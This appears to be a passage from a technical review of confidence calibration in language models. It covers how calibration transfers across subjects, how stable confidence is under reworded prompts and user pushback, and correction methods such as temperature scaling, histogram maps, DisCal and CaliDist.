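*CALIBER* directly tests whether calibration carries over to new subjects. It trains models to state calibrated confidence using only maths problems with numerical answers, then measures their calibration on GPQA (difficult science questions), TriviaQA (general trivia) and SimpleQA (short factual questions that these models nearly always get wrong). It reports results for a 7-billion-parameter model before and after training, and for a 30-billion-parameter model after training.

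| Test | 7B: accuracy after | 7B: ECE before | 7B: ECE after | 7B: AUROC before | 7B: AUROC after | 30B: ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, as in training | 0.780 | 0.208 | 0.028 | 0.644 | 0.806 | 0.022 |
| GPQA | 0.382 | 0.419 | 0.093 | 0.584 | 0.585 | 0.025 |
| TriviaQA | 0.630 | 0.276 | 0.082 | 0.763 | 0.809 | 0.111 |
| SimpleQA | 0.050 | 0.720 | 0.296 | 0.592 | 0.669 | 0.399 |

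Training on maths improved calibration everywhere, but mostly not to the level reached on maths. The clear exception was the larger model on GPQA, where ECE was 0.025 even though accuracy was 24 points lower than on maths, but the same model's ECE on SimpleQA was 0.399. The maths figures also slightly overstate performance, because the researchers used those test questions to choose which version of each model to report.

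On GPQA, training cut the smaller model's ECE by more than three quarters but left its AUROC almost unchanged. The model became less overconfident overall, but its confidence separated correct answers from incorrect ones only about as well as before.

The smaller model's confidence did respond to difficulty. Its accuracy and ECE imply a mean confidence of at least 0.75 on maths and at most 0.35 on SimpleQA, a fall of at least 0.40, while its accuracy fell by 0.73. Its confidence responded much better than before training, but the model was still badly overconfident on SimpleQA, with a mean confidence of 0.25 to 0.35 when only 5 percent of its answers were right.

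The model with the better calibration on the original subject can have the worse calibration on another. CALIBER's training rewards the confidence stated before reasoning for matching the share of attempts that succeed, and the confidence stated afterwards for matching whether the answer is right. The researchers also trained a version with the two targets swapped. On maths, the swapped 7B model had an ECE of 0.024, slightly better than the standard version's 0.028. On SimpleQA, its ECE was much worse, at 0.529 compared with 0.296.

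## Does confidence change when only the wording of the prompt changes?

Verbalized confidence hardly changes when a tester rewords the instructions for answering, but it changes about six times as much when the tester rewords the request for confidence. The stability under reworded answering instructions is only partly desirable, because many confidence scores also stay nearly the same when the model switches to an answer with a different meaning.

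### Three things a tester can reword

| Part of the prompt | Original | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which planet has the shortest year? | Which planet takes the least time to orbit the Sun? |
| Instructions | Answer the question. | Provide an answer to the question. |
| Request for confidence | How likely is it that your answer is correct, from 0 to 100? | How certain are you, from 0 to 1? |

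In the third and simplest case, the model has already answered when the request arrives, so accuracy is the same under every wording of the request, and mean confidence should be too.

Rewording the question or the instructions can change a model's answer, and in some cases it often does. Karmakar and Chatterjee compared four wordings of a sentiment test. Accuracy differed between the best and worst wording by 8 points for Phi-4-mini and by 50 for Mistral-7B, although some of the difference may come from a scoring program that read only the first character of each response.

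If a new wording lowers accuracy, mean confidence should fall by the same amount, ideally with confidence falling only on the answers that changed. But a model given only the new wording can't compare its answers with those it would have given under the old one, so it may have to lower its confidence slightly on all answers, including those that stayed the same.

Confidence should change only when the chance of being right changes. That chance usually changes when the model gives a different answer, but not always, since two wild guesses can deserve the same low confidence.

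### Robustness, stability and sensitivity

Xia and colleagues turn these ideas into three measures.

- **Robustness** compares confidence across wordings of the instructions. For each question, take the wordings that lead to an answer with the same meaning as the default wording's answer, and compute the standard deviation of the confidences. Robustness is 1 minus the average of these standard deviations.
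- **Stability** keeps the prompt fixed and samples several answers. Group the answers by meaning and compute the standard deviation of confidence within the largest group. Stability is 1 minus the average over questions.
- **Sensitivity** asks whether answers with different meanings get different confidences. Let D(G, H) be the average absolute difference in confidence between an answer in group G and one in group H. Then

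Sensitivity = average over questions of |D(largest, smallest) − D(largest, largest)|

The second term subtracts the variation that exists even among answers with the same meaning.

In an invented example, a model answers the planet question four times. Three answers are phrasings of "Mercury" and one is "Venus".

| Confidence in the three "Mercury" answers | Confidence in "Venus" | Stability | Sensitivity |
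|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.60 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.41 |

The third row is a constant score, so its stability is perfect and its robustness would be too, but its sensitivity is zero.

The last row has the same sensitivity as the first, although the model's confidence is now higher for the wrong answer than for the right one. The formula uses absolute differences, so it ignores their direction. The same problem occurred in one of Xia and colleagues' examples, where they asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model which type of lens is thicker at the edges than in the middle. The model's verbalized confidence was 1.00 for "Convex", which is wrong, and 0.00 for both "Concave" and "Concave lens", yet it scored a perfect 1.00 on both stability and sensitivity. These measures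 can therefore supplement calibration and AUROC but not replace them.

### Most methods are stable but insensitive

Xia and colleagues applied the measures to ten ways of estimating confidence, using 11 models, whose known sizes range from 7 to 123 billion parameters. The short factual questions came from Natural Questions, SciQ, TriviaQA and PopQA. To measure robustness, they paired each question with ten versions of the instructions and took the model's most likely output for each version. To measure stability and sensitivity, they sampled ten answers to one prompt. They used GPT-4o to group answers with the same meaning, and two human annotators approved at least 96 percent of its groupings in a sample.

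The next table averages the published results over the four data sets for six of the ten methods.

| Method | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the answer's tokens | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| The same, after Platt scaling | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Probability of "true" when shown its answer | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.74 |
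| Verbalized confidence | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Classifier on activations after the answer | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Classifier on activations after the question | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.70 |

The other four methods never exceeded a sensitivity of 0.07 on any data set. Xia and colleagues suggest that methods are more sensitive when they use information from the generated answer. The classifier in the last row fits this suggestion well. Its only input is the question, so it gives every answer to that question the same confidence and has a sensitivity of exactly zero. It still has the best ECE of these six methods, and it ranked first overall when Xia and colleagues combined all their measures.

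Low sensitivity partly reflects how narrowly a method spreads its confidences. Platt scaling passes every likelihood through one fitted curve, which leaves the ranking of answers unchanged, so AUROC stayed at 0.74. But it moved the confidences closer together, and sensitivity fell from 0.18 to 0.04 while robustness rose from 0.95 to 0.99. Across models and methods, stability and sensitivity had a rank correlation of −0.80, as one would expect if much of the difference between methods comes from how widely they spread their confidences.

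Dividing sensitivity by 1 minus robustness removes the effect of scale. The ratio is about 4 for verbalized confidence and for the probability of "true", but 1.6 for the classifier that reads activations after the answer. Relative to its own random variation, verbalized confidence is therefore about as sensitive as the probability of "true", though its AUROC of 0.63 is still the lowest in the table.

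A high robustness score also leaves out the cases where wording mattered most, because the measure drops every wording that led to a different answer. Small changes such as "provide an answer to the question" often changed the model's answer. On average, 88 percent of the wordings produced the default answer on TriviaQA, but only 64 percent did on PopQA, which asks about more obscure facts.

An average near 1 can also hide large swings on single questions. When Xia and colleagues asked a 123-billion-parameter Mistral model which element has the symbol Ti, it gave equivalent answers to all ten wordings of the question. Its verbalized confidence was 1.00 for five wordings and 0.00 for the other five.

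### Rewording the request for confidence

In another test, Xia and colleagues kept the answering instructions the same and used seven versions of the confidence request. Five asked for a number, on a different scale or with "certainty" or "confidence" in place of "probability". The other two offered 13 phrases, from "Almost No Chance" to "Almost certain", one as a plain list and the other as lettered options.

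Rewording the instructions gave verbalized confidence a typical standard deviation of 1.4 points (a robustness of 0.986), while rewording the request for confidence gave 8.7 points (0.913). A small part of this difference comes from converting phrases to numbers. "Almost certain" counts as 0.95, so a model that chose the top of every scale would give 1.00 five times and 0.95 twice, for a robustness of 0.977 instead of 1. Switching to phrases reduced robustness more than changing the scale or a single word, and models with up to 32 billion parameters were affected more than larger ones.

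Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found much less agreement between requests. They gave five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters 3,000 factual and maths questions each, and measured confidence in three ways:

- a number from 0 to 100
- one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea"
- a choice between answering and passing, with 1 point for a correct answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass.

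Before the test, the researchers set a rank correlation of 0.60 as the minimum for treating the number, label and choice as measures of the same thing. The correlations were 0.13 between number and label, 0.25 between label and choice, and −0.07 between number and choice.

Under the scoring rule, a model that is right with probability p scores p − 2(1 − p) points on average by answering, which is positive when p is above 2/3. To be consistent with its stated confidence, a model that gives 90 or more should always answer, but the models passed 27 percent of the time in these cases.

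These three requests differ more than ordinary paraphrases do, since the last one asks for a decision. Also, 87 percent of the confidence numbers were 90 or higher, and such a narrow range lowers correlations. The results show that small models don't act on the confidence they state, but the results probably exaggerate the effect of minor rewording.

The same study contains a real example of a nearly constant score that looks good by expected calibration error (ECE). On 842 questions, the models' accuracy was 28 percent. After recalibration, the confidence from the labels had an ECE of 0.033, about half the 0.068 of sampling agreement, mostly because it stayed near 28 percent for every question. Its Brier score was 0.171, worse than the 0.147 of sampling agreement but better than the 0.202 of a constant confidence equal to the models' accuracy.

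Remarks that have nothing to do with the question can also change a model's stated confidence. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) put short critical, approving or irrelevant remarks before the prompts of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. All three kinds of remark raised stated confidence, and prompt tone could weaken the link between that confidence and the models' token probabilities. Telling the models to make their stated confidence match those probabilities had no significant effect.

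Token-based measures in which the model checks its own answer also depend on wording. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) found this mainly on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, but tested only two wordings.

Different wordings of a request seem to draw on some of the same processes inside a model. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) located the ten components of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that contributed most to inflated confidence. Six to eight of them stayed in the top ten under three other wordings of the request. The evidence comes from one small model and one data set, but it suggests that rewording changes how a model reports its confidence more than it changes where the confidence comes from.

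### Overconfidence under every wording

Better wording didn't fix overconfidence on hard questions in Karmakar and Chatterjee's test. They tested five small models on MMLU-Pro, a difficult set of questions with up to ten options, using five versions of the prompt. They left out versions in which too few confidences were readable.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE, token probability | ECE, verbalized |
|---|---|---|---|
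| Gemma-3-4B | 0.157 | 0.497 | 0.783 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.259 | 0.315 | 0.673 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.294 | 0.192 | 0.608 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.227 | 0.085 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.275 | 0.125 | 0.707 |

Mean verbalized confidence was 60 to 78 points above accuracy. It was also 25 to 60 points above the mean token probability for the same answers, so the token probabilities indicated uncertainty that the stated confidence did not. Every model remained overconfident when asked for a percentage instead of a decimal, and the results changed by less than 10 points for four of the five.

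These gaps may not carry over to frontier models. A model's mean confidence can't exceed 100 percent, so its overconfidence can't exceed its error rate. The five models got 71 to 84 percent of the questions wrong, which left room for large gaps, while a model that gets 10 percent wrong can be overconfident by at most 10 points. On easier tests, even these small models showed no consistent difference between verbalized and token-probability calibration. A frontier model could still be badly overconfident on questions that are as hard for it as MMLU-Pro is for a 4-billion-parameter model, but this test can't show that.

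### Deliberate rewording and pushback

Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, used software to search for prompt changes that would lower the model's stated confidence, rather than testing ordinary paraphrases. The changes reduced average confidence by up to 30 percent and often changed the answers. Most of the defences they tried were ineffective or made the problem worse. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, and checked the results on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B.

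A search for the most damaging wording gives little evidence of how often users would happen to use such wording. The lower confidence may also be appropriate, since accuracy may have fallen too.

Users can also pressure a model after it has answered. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) gave nine reasoning models 700 multiple-choice questions and challenged every correct answer eight times. In some challenges they only expressed doubt, such as by asking "Are you sure?" In others they claimed that most people disagreed, or suggested a particular wrong answer.

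Averaged over the eight rounds, seven of the nine models were right at least 95 percent of the time. GPT-4o, an older model without extended reasoning, was right 91 percent of the time, and Claude 4.5 was lowest at 86 percent.

Confidence was barely related to correctness under this pressure, with a correlation of 0.07 and an AUROC of 0.57. Li and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence caused by long reasoning, but other explanations fit their figures at least as well.

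Confidence varied little, with a mean of 93.5 percent and a standard deviation of 4.4 points. Even perfectly calibrated confidence with that mean and spread would have a correlation of only 0.18 with correctness. The measured correlation of 0.07 is lower, but the shortfall is smaller than a comparison with a correlation of 1 would suggest.

The formula itself may have produced the narrow range. Li and colleagues take the geometric mean of the probabilities of five items: "The", "correct", "answer", the colon and the answer letter. Once the model has started this set phrase, the first four are nearly certain. If each has a probability of 1 and the letter has 0.60, the score is

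(1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.60)^(1/5) = 0.90

Even a letter with a probability of 0.25, the same as a random guess among four options, would score 0.76. The lowest score Li and colleagues report is 0.75.

The averages also don't show overconfidence. Mean accuracy during the challenges was about 95 percent across the nine models, slightly above the mean confidence. But even a calibrated model would look underconfident here, because the test includes only questions that the models first answered correctly.

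The correlation may not describe all nine models either, because the analysis covers 579 questions, in three groups of 193, and GPT-5.1 alone began with 578 correct answers. The finding suggests caution about one token-based score. It doesn't prove that reasoning models have no usable confidence under pressure, since Li and colleagues didn't test sampling agreement.

### Close variants of easy questions

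Even the strongest models fail on some variants of questions they can answer. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts form 136 families of four close variants.

The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the prompts correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated tries and the variants in a family, the average fell to 85.8 percent (range 80.5 to 92.4). Each of these models succeeded at least once in four tries for every family, so the failures reflect inconsistency more than a lack of ability.

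Wording is only one possible cause of the drop. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, the variants change the wording, the objects or the layout, so many are new questions rather than paraphrases. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. Some of the drop would also occur even if wording had no effect, because a model that answers each prompt correctly 97 percent of the time, with independent errors, would get all four right only 88.5 percent of the time (0.97⁴).

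Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five earlier models had answered incorrectly at least once in four tries, so failures are more common than they would be in ordinary use.

Humanity's First Exam measures accuracy but not confidence, so it doesn't show whether models are less confident on the variants they get wrong. If the best models reported a confidence of 0.97 on every prompt, their confidence would almost exactly match their average accuracy, but it wouldn't help identify which answers were wrong. A tester could record confidence for every prompt and compute AUROC within each family, which would show whether a model tends to be less confident on the variants it fails than on the others in that family.

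## Can confidence be corrected for perturbed inputs?

Simple corrections remove much of the calibration error on lightly perturbed text, even when fitted only on clean text. They work less well when a perturbation lowers accuracy but barely changes the model's confidence, because the confidence then gives no sign of the drop in accuracy. Fixing the spelling recovers some accuracy but hardly affects calibration. Asking the model several times can reveal errors that a single confidence score misses, but it takes several times as much compute.

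### Adjusting the output

Temperature scaling divides each option's score s by a number T, the temperature, before turning the scores into probabilities:

p_T(y) = exp(s_y / T) / Σ_k exp(s_k / T)

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. Applying a temperature T is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that they sum to 1. Suppose a model gives the planet question's four options 0.90, 0.06, 0.02 and 0.02. With T = 2, taking square roots and rescaling gives about 0.64, 0.17, 0.10 and 0.10. The order of the options never changes, so the model's answers and accuracy stay the same.

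Yu and colleagues fitted one temperature per model on 840 clean French questions, choosing the value that gave the correct options the highest average log-probability. They then applied these temperatures to other questions with strong surface errors. For comparison, they also fitted temperatures on damaged text. ECE is in percentage points.

| Model | T from clean text | T from damaged text | ECE on damaged text, uncorrected | ECE with clean-text T |
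|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.15 | 1.17 | 5.6 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.22 | 1.22 | 6.0 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.82 | 0.80 | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 2.03 | 2.10 | 24.2 | 5.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.89 | 1.81 | 16.8 | 6.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 2.38 | 2.37 | 16.6 | 3.1 |

The temperatures fitted on clean and damaged text are almost the same, so fitting on damaged text would have helped very little. With this many questions, even a perfectly calibrated model would show a calibration error of roughly 1.5 to 2 points by chance, so the Qwen models have little measurable error left. The two smaller Gemma models are still clearly miscalibrated.

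Using one temperature for all seven tests in the benchmark, though, made the probabilities worse on some of them, as measured by log-likelihood. Fitting a separate temperature for each test reversed most of those losses.

A histogram map is an alternative that needs only each answer's confidence and whether the answer was correct. The tester sorts labelled answers into bins by confidence, then replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin. For the ten invented answers in the first section, 0.95 would become 0.75, and both 0.75 and 0.40 would become 0.50. This also works for verbalized confidence, where no option probabilities are available. However, answers in the same bin become tied, which loses some ranking information.

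Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, tested whether such a map still works on altered text. They used Laya, a small open decision model, and questions that a language model had written and labelled. They fitted the map on clean text and applied it to the same questions under six conditions, including typos, missing punctuation and text cut in half. Upper-case text lowered accuracy the most, from 68 to 50 percent.

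| Upper-case text | ECE, averaged over question types |
|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.260 |
| Map fitted on clean text | 0.169 |
| Map fitted on upper-case text | 0.116 |

The clean-text map lowered Laya's ECE on upper-case text from 0.260 to 0.169, which is 63 percent of the possible reduction to 0.116. Laya was then about as badly calibrated on upper-case text as it was on clean text without correction, where its ECE was 0.170. For Maya-v1, a version of Laya with further training, the map achieved only 38 percent of the possible reduction. Even these figures may be optimistic, because the test reused the questions on which the map was fitted, while real users would also ask new ones.

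### When does a correction carry over?

A map from confidence to accuracy fitted on clean text stays correct on perturbed text if answers with the same confidence are equally accurate on both. Overall accuracy can still fall, as long as more answers get lower confidence.

Suppose a model gives half its answers on clean inputs a confidence of 0.95 and the other half 0.75. It is right on 85 percent of the first half and 55 percent of the second, so a correction map fitted to these answers changes 0.95 to 0.85 and 0.75 to 0.55. Suppose also that two perturbations lower accuracy by the same amount, but in different ways.

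| | Share of answers at 0.95 | Accuracy at 0.95 | Accuracy at 0.75 | Overall accuracy | Mean confidence after the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 50% | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| Perturbation 1 | 25% | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Perturbation 2 | 50% | 0.775 | 0.475 | 0.625 | 0.700 |

Under perturbation 1, the model is less confident about more of its answers, and the map is still exactly right. Under perturbation 2, the confidences don't change, so the corrected model is overconfident by 0.075, the full drop in accuracy.

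A tester therefore can't tell from the drop in accuracy alone whether a correction will carry over. This fits the weak link Afrin and Shihab found between two subjects' difference in accuracy and how well a correction transferred.

The French questions were mostly like perturbation 1, since confidence fell about as much as accuracy. The misspelled maths problems that Yadav and colleagues gave to LLaDA were much closer to perturbation 2, since accuracy fell by 19 points and mean confidence by less than one. A perfect map for the clean problems would lower mean confidence on them to 56 percent, which was LLaDA's accuracy there. It would probably lower mean confidence on the misspelled problems to about the same level, shrinking the gap between confidence and accuracy on them from 61 points to about 19. The map would correct only the overconfidence that LLaDA already had on clean text.

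If software can detect a perturbation, it can use a separate calibration map for perturbed inputs. Upper-case text is trivial to detect. Typos may be detectable too, as they were in LLaDA's activations. The tester still needs labelled answers to perturbed questions to fit the separate map.

### Groups that need opposite corrections

A single temperature can make calibration worse. Laya was overconfident by 0.22 on clean questions with twelve options and underconfident by 0.05 on those with three to five. These errors partly cancelled, so its ECE across all 1,065 clean questions was only 0.073. Khan and Misri fitted one temperature to all the questions and got 2.43, which raised the ECE to 0.173. With separate fits, the temperature was 4.20 for the twelve-option questions and 0.75 for the others.

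Fitting a separate temperature for each question type cut the average ECE within types from 0.143 to 0.073 on random splits, where the fitting and test questions came from the same seven sets. When Khan and Misri held out one whole set at a time, the average was 0.099, and ECE rose on two of the seven sets. Across 33 versions of the model, separate temperatures helped 31 on random splits but only 21 when a whole set was held out, so a correction that looks reliable on the usual random splits can fail on new data.

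Temperature scaling needs few labels because it fits only one number. With ten labelled answers per question type, its average ECE was 0.089. Histogram maps needed about 40 per type to reach a similar ECE.

Software that only has to decide which answers to accept can use a separate confidence threshold for each question type instead of correcting the confidence. Khan and Misri looked for thresholds that would keep errors among accepted answers to 10 percent. A single threshold accepted 6.9 percent of answers when applied to Laya's original confidence and 46.3 percent when applied to the corrected confidence. Separate thresholds for each question type, applied to the original confidence, accepted 45.4 percent. None of the three methods reliably kept errors below the target.

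### Cleaning the input

The most direct remedy for typos is to fix them before the text reaches the model. Yu and colleagues ran the French questions through LanguageTool, a spelling and grammar checker. They accepted its first suggestion for each problem only if it restored an apostrophe or accents, or replaced one letter with its neighbour on a French keyboard.

| Model | Accuracy lost to strong errors (points) | Accuracy regained by restoration (points) | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken |
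|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.79 | 0.92 | 83 | 52 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.31 | 0.77 | 73 | 47 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.68 | 0.33 | 64 | 53 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.34 | 0.63 | 146 | 125 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.16 | 0.21 | 87 | 80 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.63 | 0.24 | 64 | 56 |

Restoration recovered a little under half of the lost accuracy on average across the models. The gains are small compared with the noise, and for several models the 95 percent interval includes zero. They are small because restoration broke almost as many answers as it fixed (last two columns). The checker may have caused this by sometimes choosing the wrong word. Restoration changed accuracy on clean text by at most 0.06 points, so running it on every input seems to carry little risk.

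Restoring the damaged text barely changed calibration. Gemma-3-4B's ECE on strongly damaged text was 24.2 points before restoration and 24.3 after. This is unsurprising because most of its miscalibration was already present on clean text.

Combining restoration with the clean-text temperature gave the best Brier score and log-likelihood for every model at both levels of damage, but the two steps contributed very different amounts. The following Brier scores are for strongly damaged text, on a scale from 0 to 2.

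| Model | Neither | Restoration only | Temperature only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.388 | 0.378 | 0.384 | 0.374 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.608 | 0.607 | 0.516 | 0.512 |

Qwen3-8B was already fairly well calibrated, so it gained more from better spelling. Almost all of Gemma-3-4B's gain came from the temperature. Adding restoration to the temperature lowered ECE in only five of the twelve comparisons and never changed it by more than a point.

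These results probably overstate how well restoration works, because the rules for accepting a correction mirror the rules that created the errors. Real users also drop letters, swap them and mistype the first letter of a word, and the acceptance rules would reject most corrections of those errors.

Restoration is also a poor way to handle dialect, because a dialect isn't a set of errors. Rewriting it can change the model's answer for reasons other than spelling, as it did with the sentiment labels of posts in African American English.

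### Using disagreement between samples

Sampling agreement stayed much better calibrated than the likelihood of the final answer on misspelled maths problems. DisCal, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, combines the two:

1. Give the model the misspelled problem five times. The first answer is the one the user gets.
2. Compute the share π(z) of the five samples that gave each answer z.
3. Compute two measures of agreement. Stability S is the largest share, and entropy H = −Σ π(z) ln π(z) measures how spread out the answers are.
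4. Compute C, the geometric mean of the token probabilities of the first final answer.
5. Combine S and H into a factor between 0 and 1, g = 1/(1 + exp(−(w_H·H + w_S·S + b))).
6. Report C·g as the confidence.

The untrained version sets the weights w_H, w_S and b to −1, 1 and 0. Suppose the five samples split 3–1–1 and the likelihood C is 0.95. Then S = 0.6 and H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 2 × 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.95. The weighted sum in the exponent is −0.95 + 0.60 = −0.35, so g = 0.41 and the confidence is 0.95 × 0.41 = 0.39. If all five samples agree and C is still 0.95, then S = 1 and H = 0, so g = 0.73 and the confidence is 0.69.

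Training changed the weights to about −3.11, 1.21 and 0.90. The next table applies both versions to several splits, always with C = 0.95.

| Split of five answers | S | H | Untrained confidence | Trained confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 1.0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| 4–1 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 3–2 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| 3–1–1 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| All different | 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.19 | 0.02 |

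Simple sampling agreement would be 0.6 for both a 3–2 and a 3–1–1 split among five answers. Because DisCal also uses entropy, it can give lower confidence to the 3–1–1 split, where the minority answers differ from each other.

But neither S nor H depends on which answer the user gets. If four samples give 42 and one gives 36, DisCal uses the same factor whether the first answer was 42 or 36. With the answers in random order, the user gets 36 in a fifth of such cases. In the house-repair problem described earlier, no other sample matched the first answer, $65,000. DisCal lowered the confidence in that answer from 0.95 to 0.06, but only because the five answers were so scattered. Using the share of samples that match the answer the user gets would be a natural improvement.

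DisCal produced large gains for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on problems with errors in 30 percent of the words. SVAMP contains simple arithmetic word problems, and expected calibration error (ECE) is in points.

| Confidence | SVAMP: ECE | AUROC | GSM8K: ECE | AUROC | AIME: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the final answer | 26.7 | 0.64 | 35.8 | 0.58 | 47.2 | 0.69 |
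| Sampling agreement | 8.8 | 0.76 | 14.1 | 0.81 | 28.2 | 0.74 |
| DisCal, untrained | 13.2 | 0.83 | 12.5 | 0.84 | 10.8 | 0.89 |
| DisCal, trained | 5.2 | 0.82 | 4.9 | 0.85 | 8.0 | 0.89 |

The paper's reported ECE reduction of "up to 39.21%" is in percentage points. ECE fell from 47.2 to 8.0 on AIME, a relative reduction of 83 percent. Training improved ECE but left AUROC almost unchanged, so someone who only wants to find the answers most likely to be wrong could use the untrained version, which needs no labels.

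DisCal can also work without token probabilities. When Zhang and colleagues left out the likelihood C in a test on another model, Skywork-7B, AUROC on GSM8K fell slightly but still rounded to 0.82, while ECE rose from 5.9 to 11.7 points. Using more than five samples brought little further improvement.

The main weakness in the evidence is that the training problems had the same kind and strength of noise as the test problems. Zhang and colleagues trained the weights on GSM8K and reused them on SVAMP and AIME, so the test covers new problems of different difficulty. But their mixture of random symbols and digits is harsher than ordinary typing errors, so the results are weaker evidence about those. On GSM8K problems where every error swapped two letters, DisCal only lowered ECE from 14.9 to 12.6 points, compared with 55.7 to 9.6 for substituted characters. AUROC still rose from 0.59 to 0.87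 on the swaps, so the ranking improved much more reliably than the calibration.

The value of g could also be too low on clean problems. With the trained weights, it is at most 0.89, even if all five samples agree. A model that is right 97 percent of the time when its samples agree would be underconfident by at least 8 points on those answers.

Zhang and colleagues give one example with real typos. The question is how much more likely, "expressed as a percentage", a person is to roll a number greater than 3 than to roll two even numbers in a row. The probabilities are 50 and 25 percent. Three sampled answers were 25 percent and two were 100 percent, and DisCal lowered the confidence from 0.9995 to 0.39. Zhang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to typos such as "numbre" and "htan". But the question is ambiguous even when spelled correctly, since 50 percent is both 25 percentage points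 and 100 percent more than 25 percent. Lowering the confidence may have been right, but the example is weak evidence that DisCal detects the effects of typos.

### Using resistance to misleading hints

In *CaliDist*, Jawad and Caragea (2026) test whether hints can change a model's answer, rather than repeating the same prompt. After the model chooses an option with confidence p, they repeat the question once for each other option, adding a hint that favours it. Some hints are assertions, such as "An expert says that the answer is" followed by a wrong option. Others are only questions about whether the answer could be that option, or misleading sentences inserted into the text itself.

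Let p_j be the model's confidence in whatever it answers after hint j, with k hints in total. CaliDist computes

μ = (1/k) Σ p_j, counting only the hints after which the answer changed

δ = |p − average of all p_j|

λ = (1 − μ) / (δ + 10⁻¹⁰)

A high λ is meant to show that neither the answer nor the confidence changed much. The method rescales λ to run from 0 to 10 and multiplies the original confidence by 1/(1 + exp(−β(λ − α))). It uses 200 labelled questions per task to set the rescaling and the values of α and β.

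Jawad and Caragea illustrate this with α = 2 and β = 1, starting from a confidence of 0.9 each time:

| Reaction to the hints | μ | δ | λ | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes its answer every time, with confidence 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.24 |
| Mostly keeps its answer, but confidence falls to 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 0.41 |
| Mostly keeps its answer and its confidence | 0.05 | 0 | Very large | 0.90 |

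The formula can make a completely suggestible model look far more reliable than one that never changes its answer. Suppose a model accepts every wrong hint with a confidence of 0.90. Then μ = 0.90 and δ = 0, so λ is 0.10 divided by 10⁻¹⁰, or one billion. A model that never changes its answer, but whose confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.80, gets a λ of only 10. The problem is most likely with verbalized confidence, because models often repeat the same round number.

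When confidence is measured from token probabilities, the reported reductions in expected calibration error (ECE) are large. Averaged over seven tests, Llama-3.1-8B's ECE fell from 15.2 points to between 4.1 and 4.5, depending on the kind of hint. Temperature scaling lowered it to 7.4. Using agreement among 15 samples as the confidence measure gave 18.7, worse than the uncorrected confidence. For GPT-4o-Mini, on three tests, ECE fell from 20.6 to between 2.8 and 4.1.

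With verbalized confidence, GPT-4o-Mini's ECE was 11.9 before correction and 10.9 to 12.2 afterwards, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's was 12.7 before and 12.3 to 13.0 afterwards. CaliDist therefore did almost nothing for users of these two commercial models who can see only text.

The comparison with sampling agreement is uneven because only CaliDist learned from labelled answers, 200 per task. Any correction fitted on labels can fix general overconfidence. When Jawad and Caragea fitted two standard corrections of Llama's probabilities on the same 200 labels, CaliDist's advantage was small. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, ECE was 2.8 points for CaliDist and 3.3 and 3.5 for the other two, a difference that chance could easily produce with 1,000 questions. CaliDist's Brier score on MNLI was slightly worse than one of the other two scores.

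Temperature scaling helped Qwen3-8B surprisingly little, lowering its average ECE from 26.3 to 24.1 points, while CaliDist with assertions reached 3.8. The temperature-scaling baseline may have been poorly fitted, because a high enough temperature can bring any overconfident model's mean confidence down to its accuracy, as long as the model does better than guessing.

AUROC gives better evidence for the hints, because lowering confidence overall can't improve it. For Qwen3-8B, it rose on all four tests reported, for example from 0.61 to 0.71 on sorting questions by topic. The hints therefore seem to reveal which answers are fragile.

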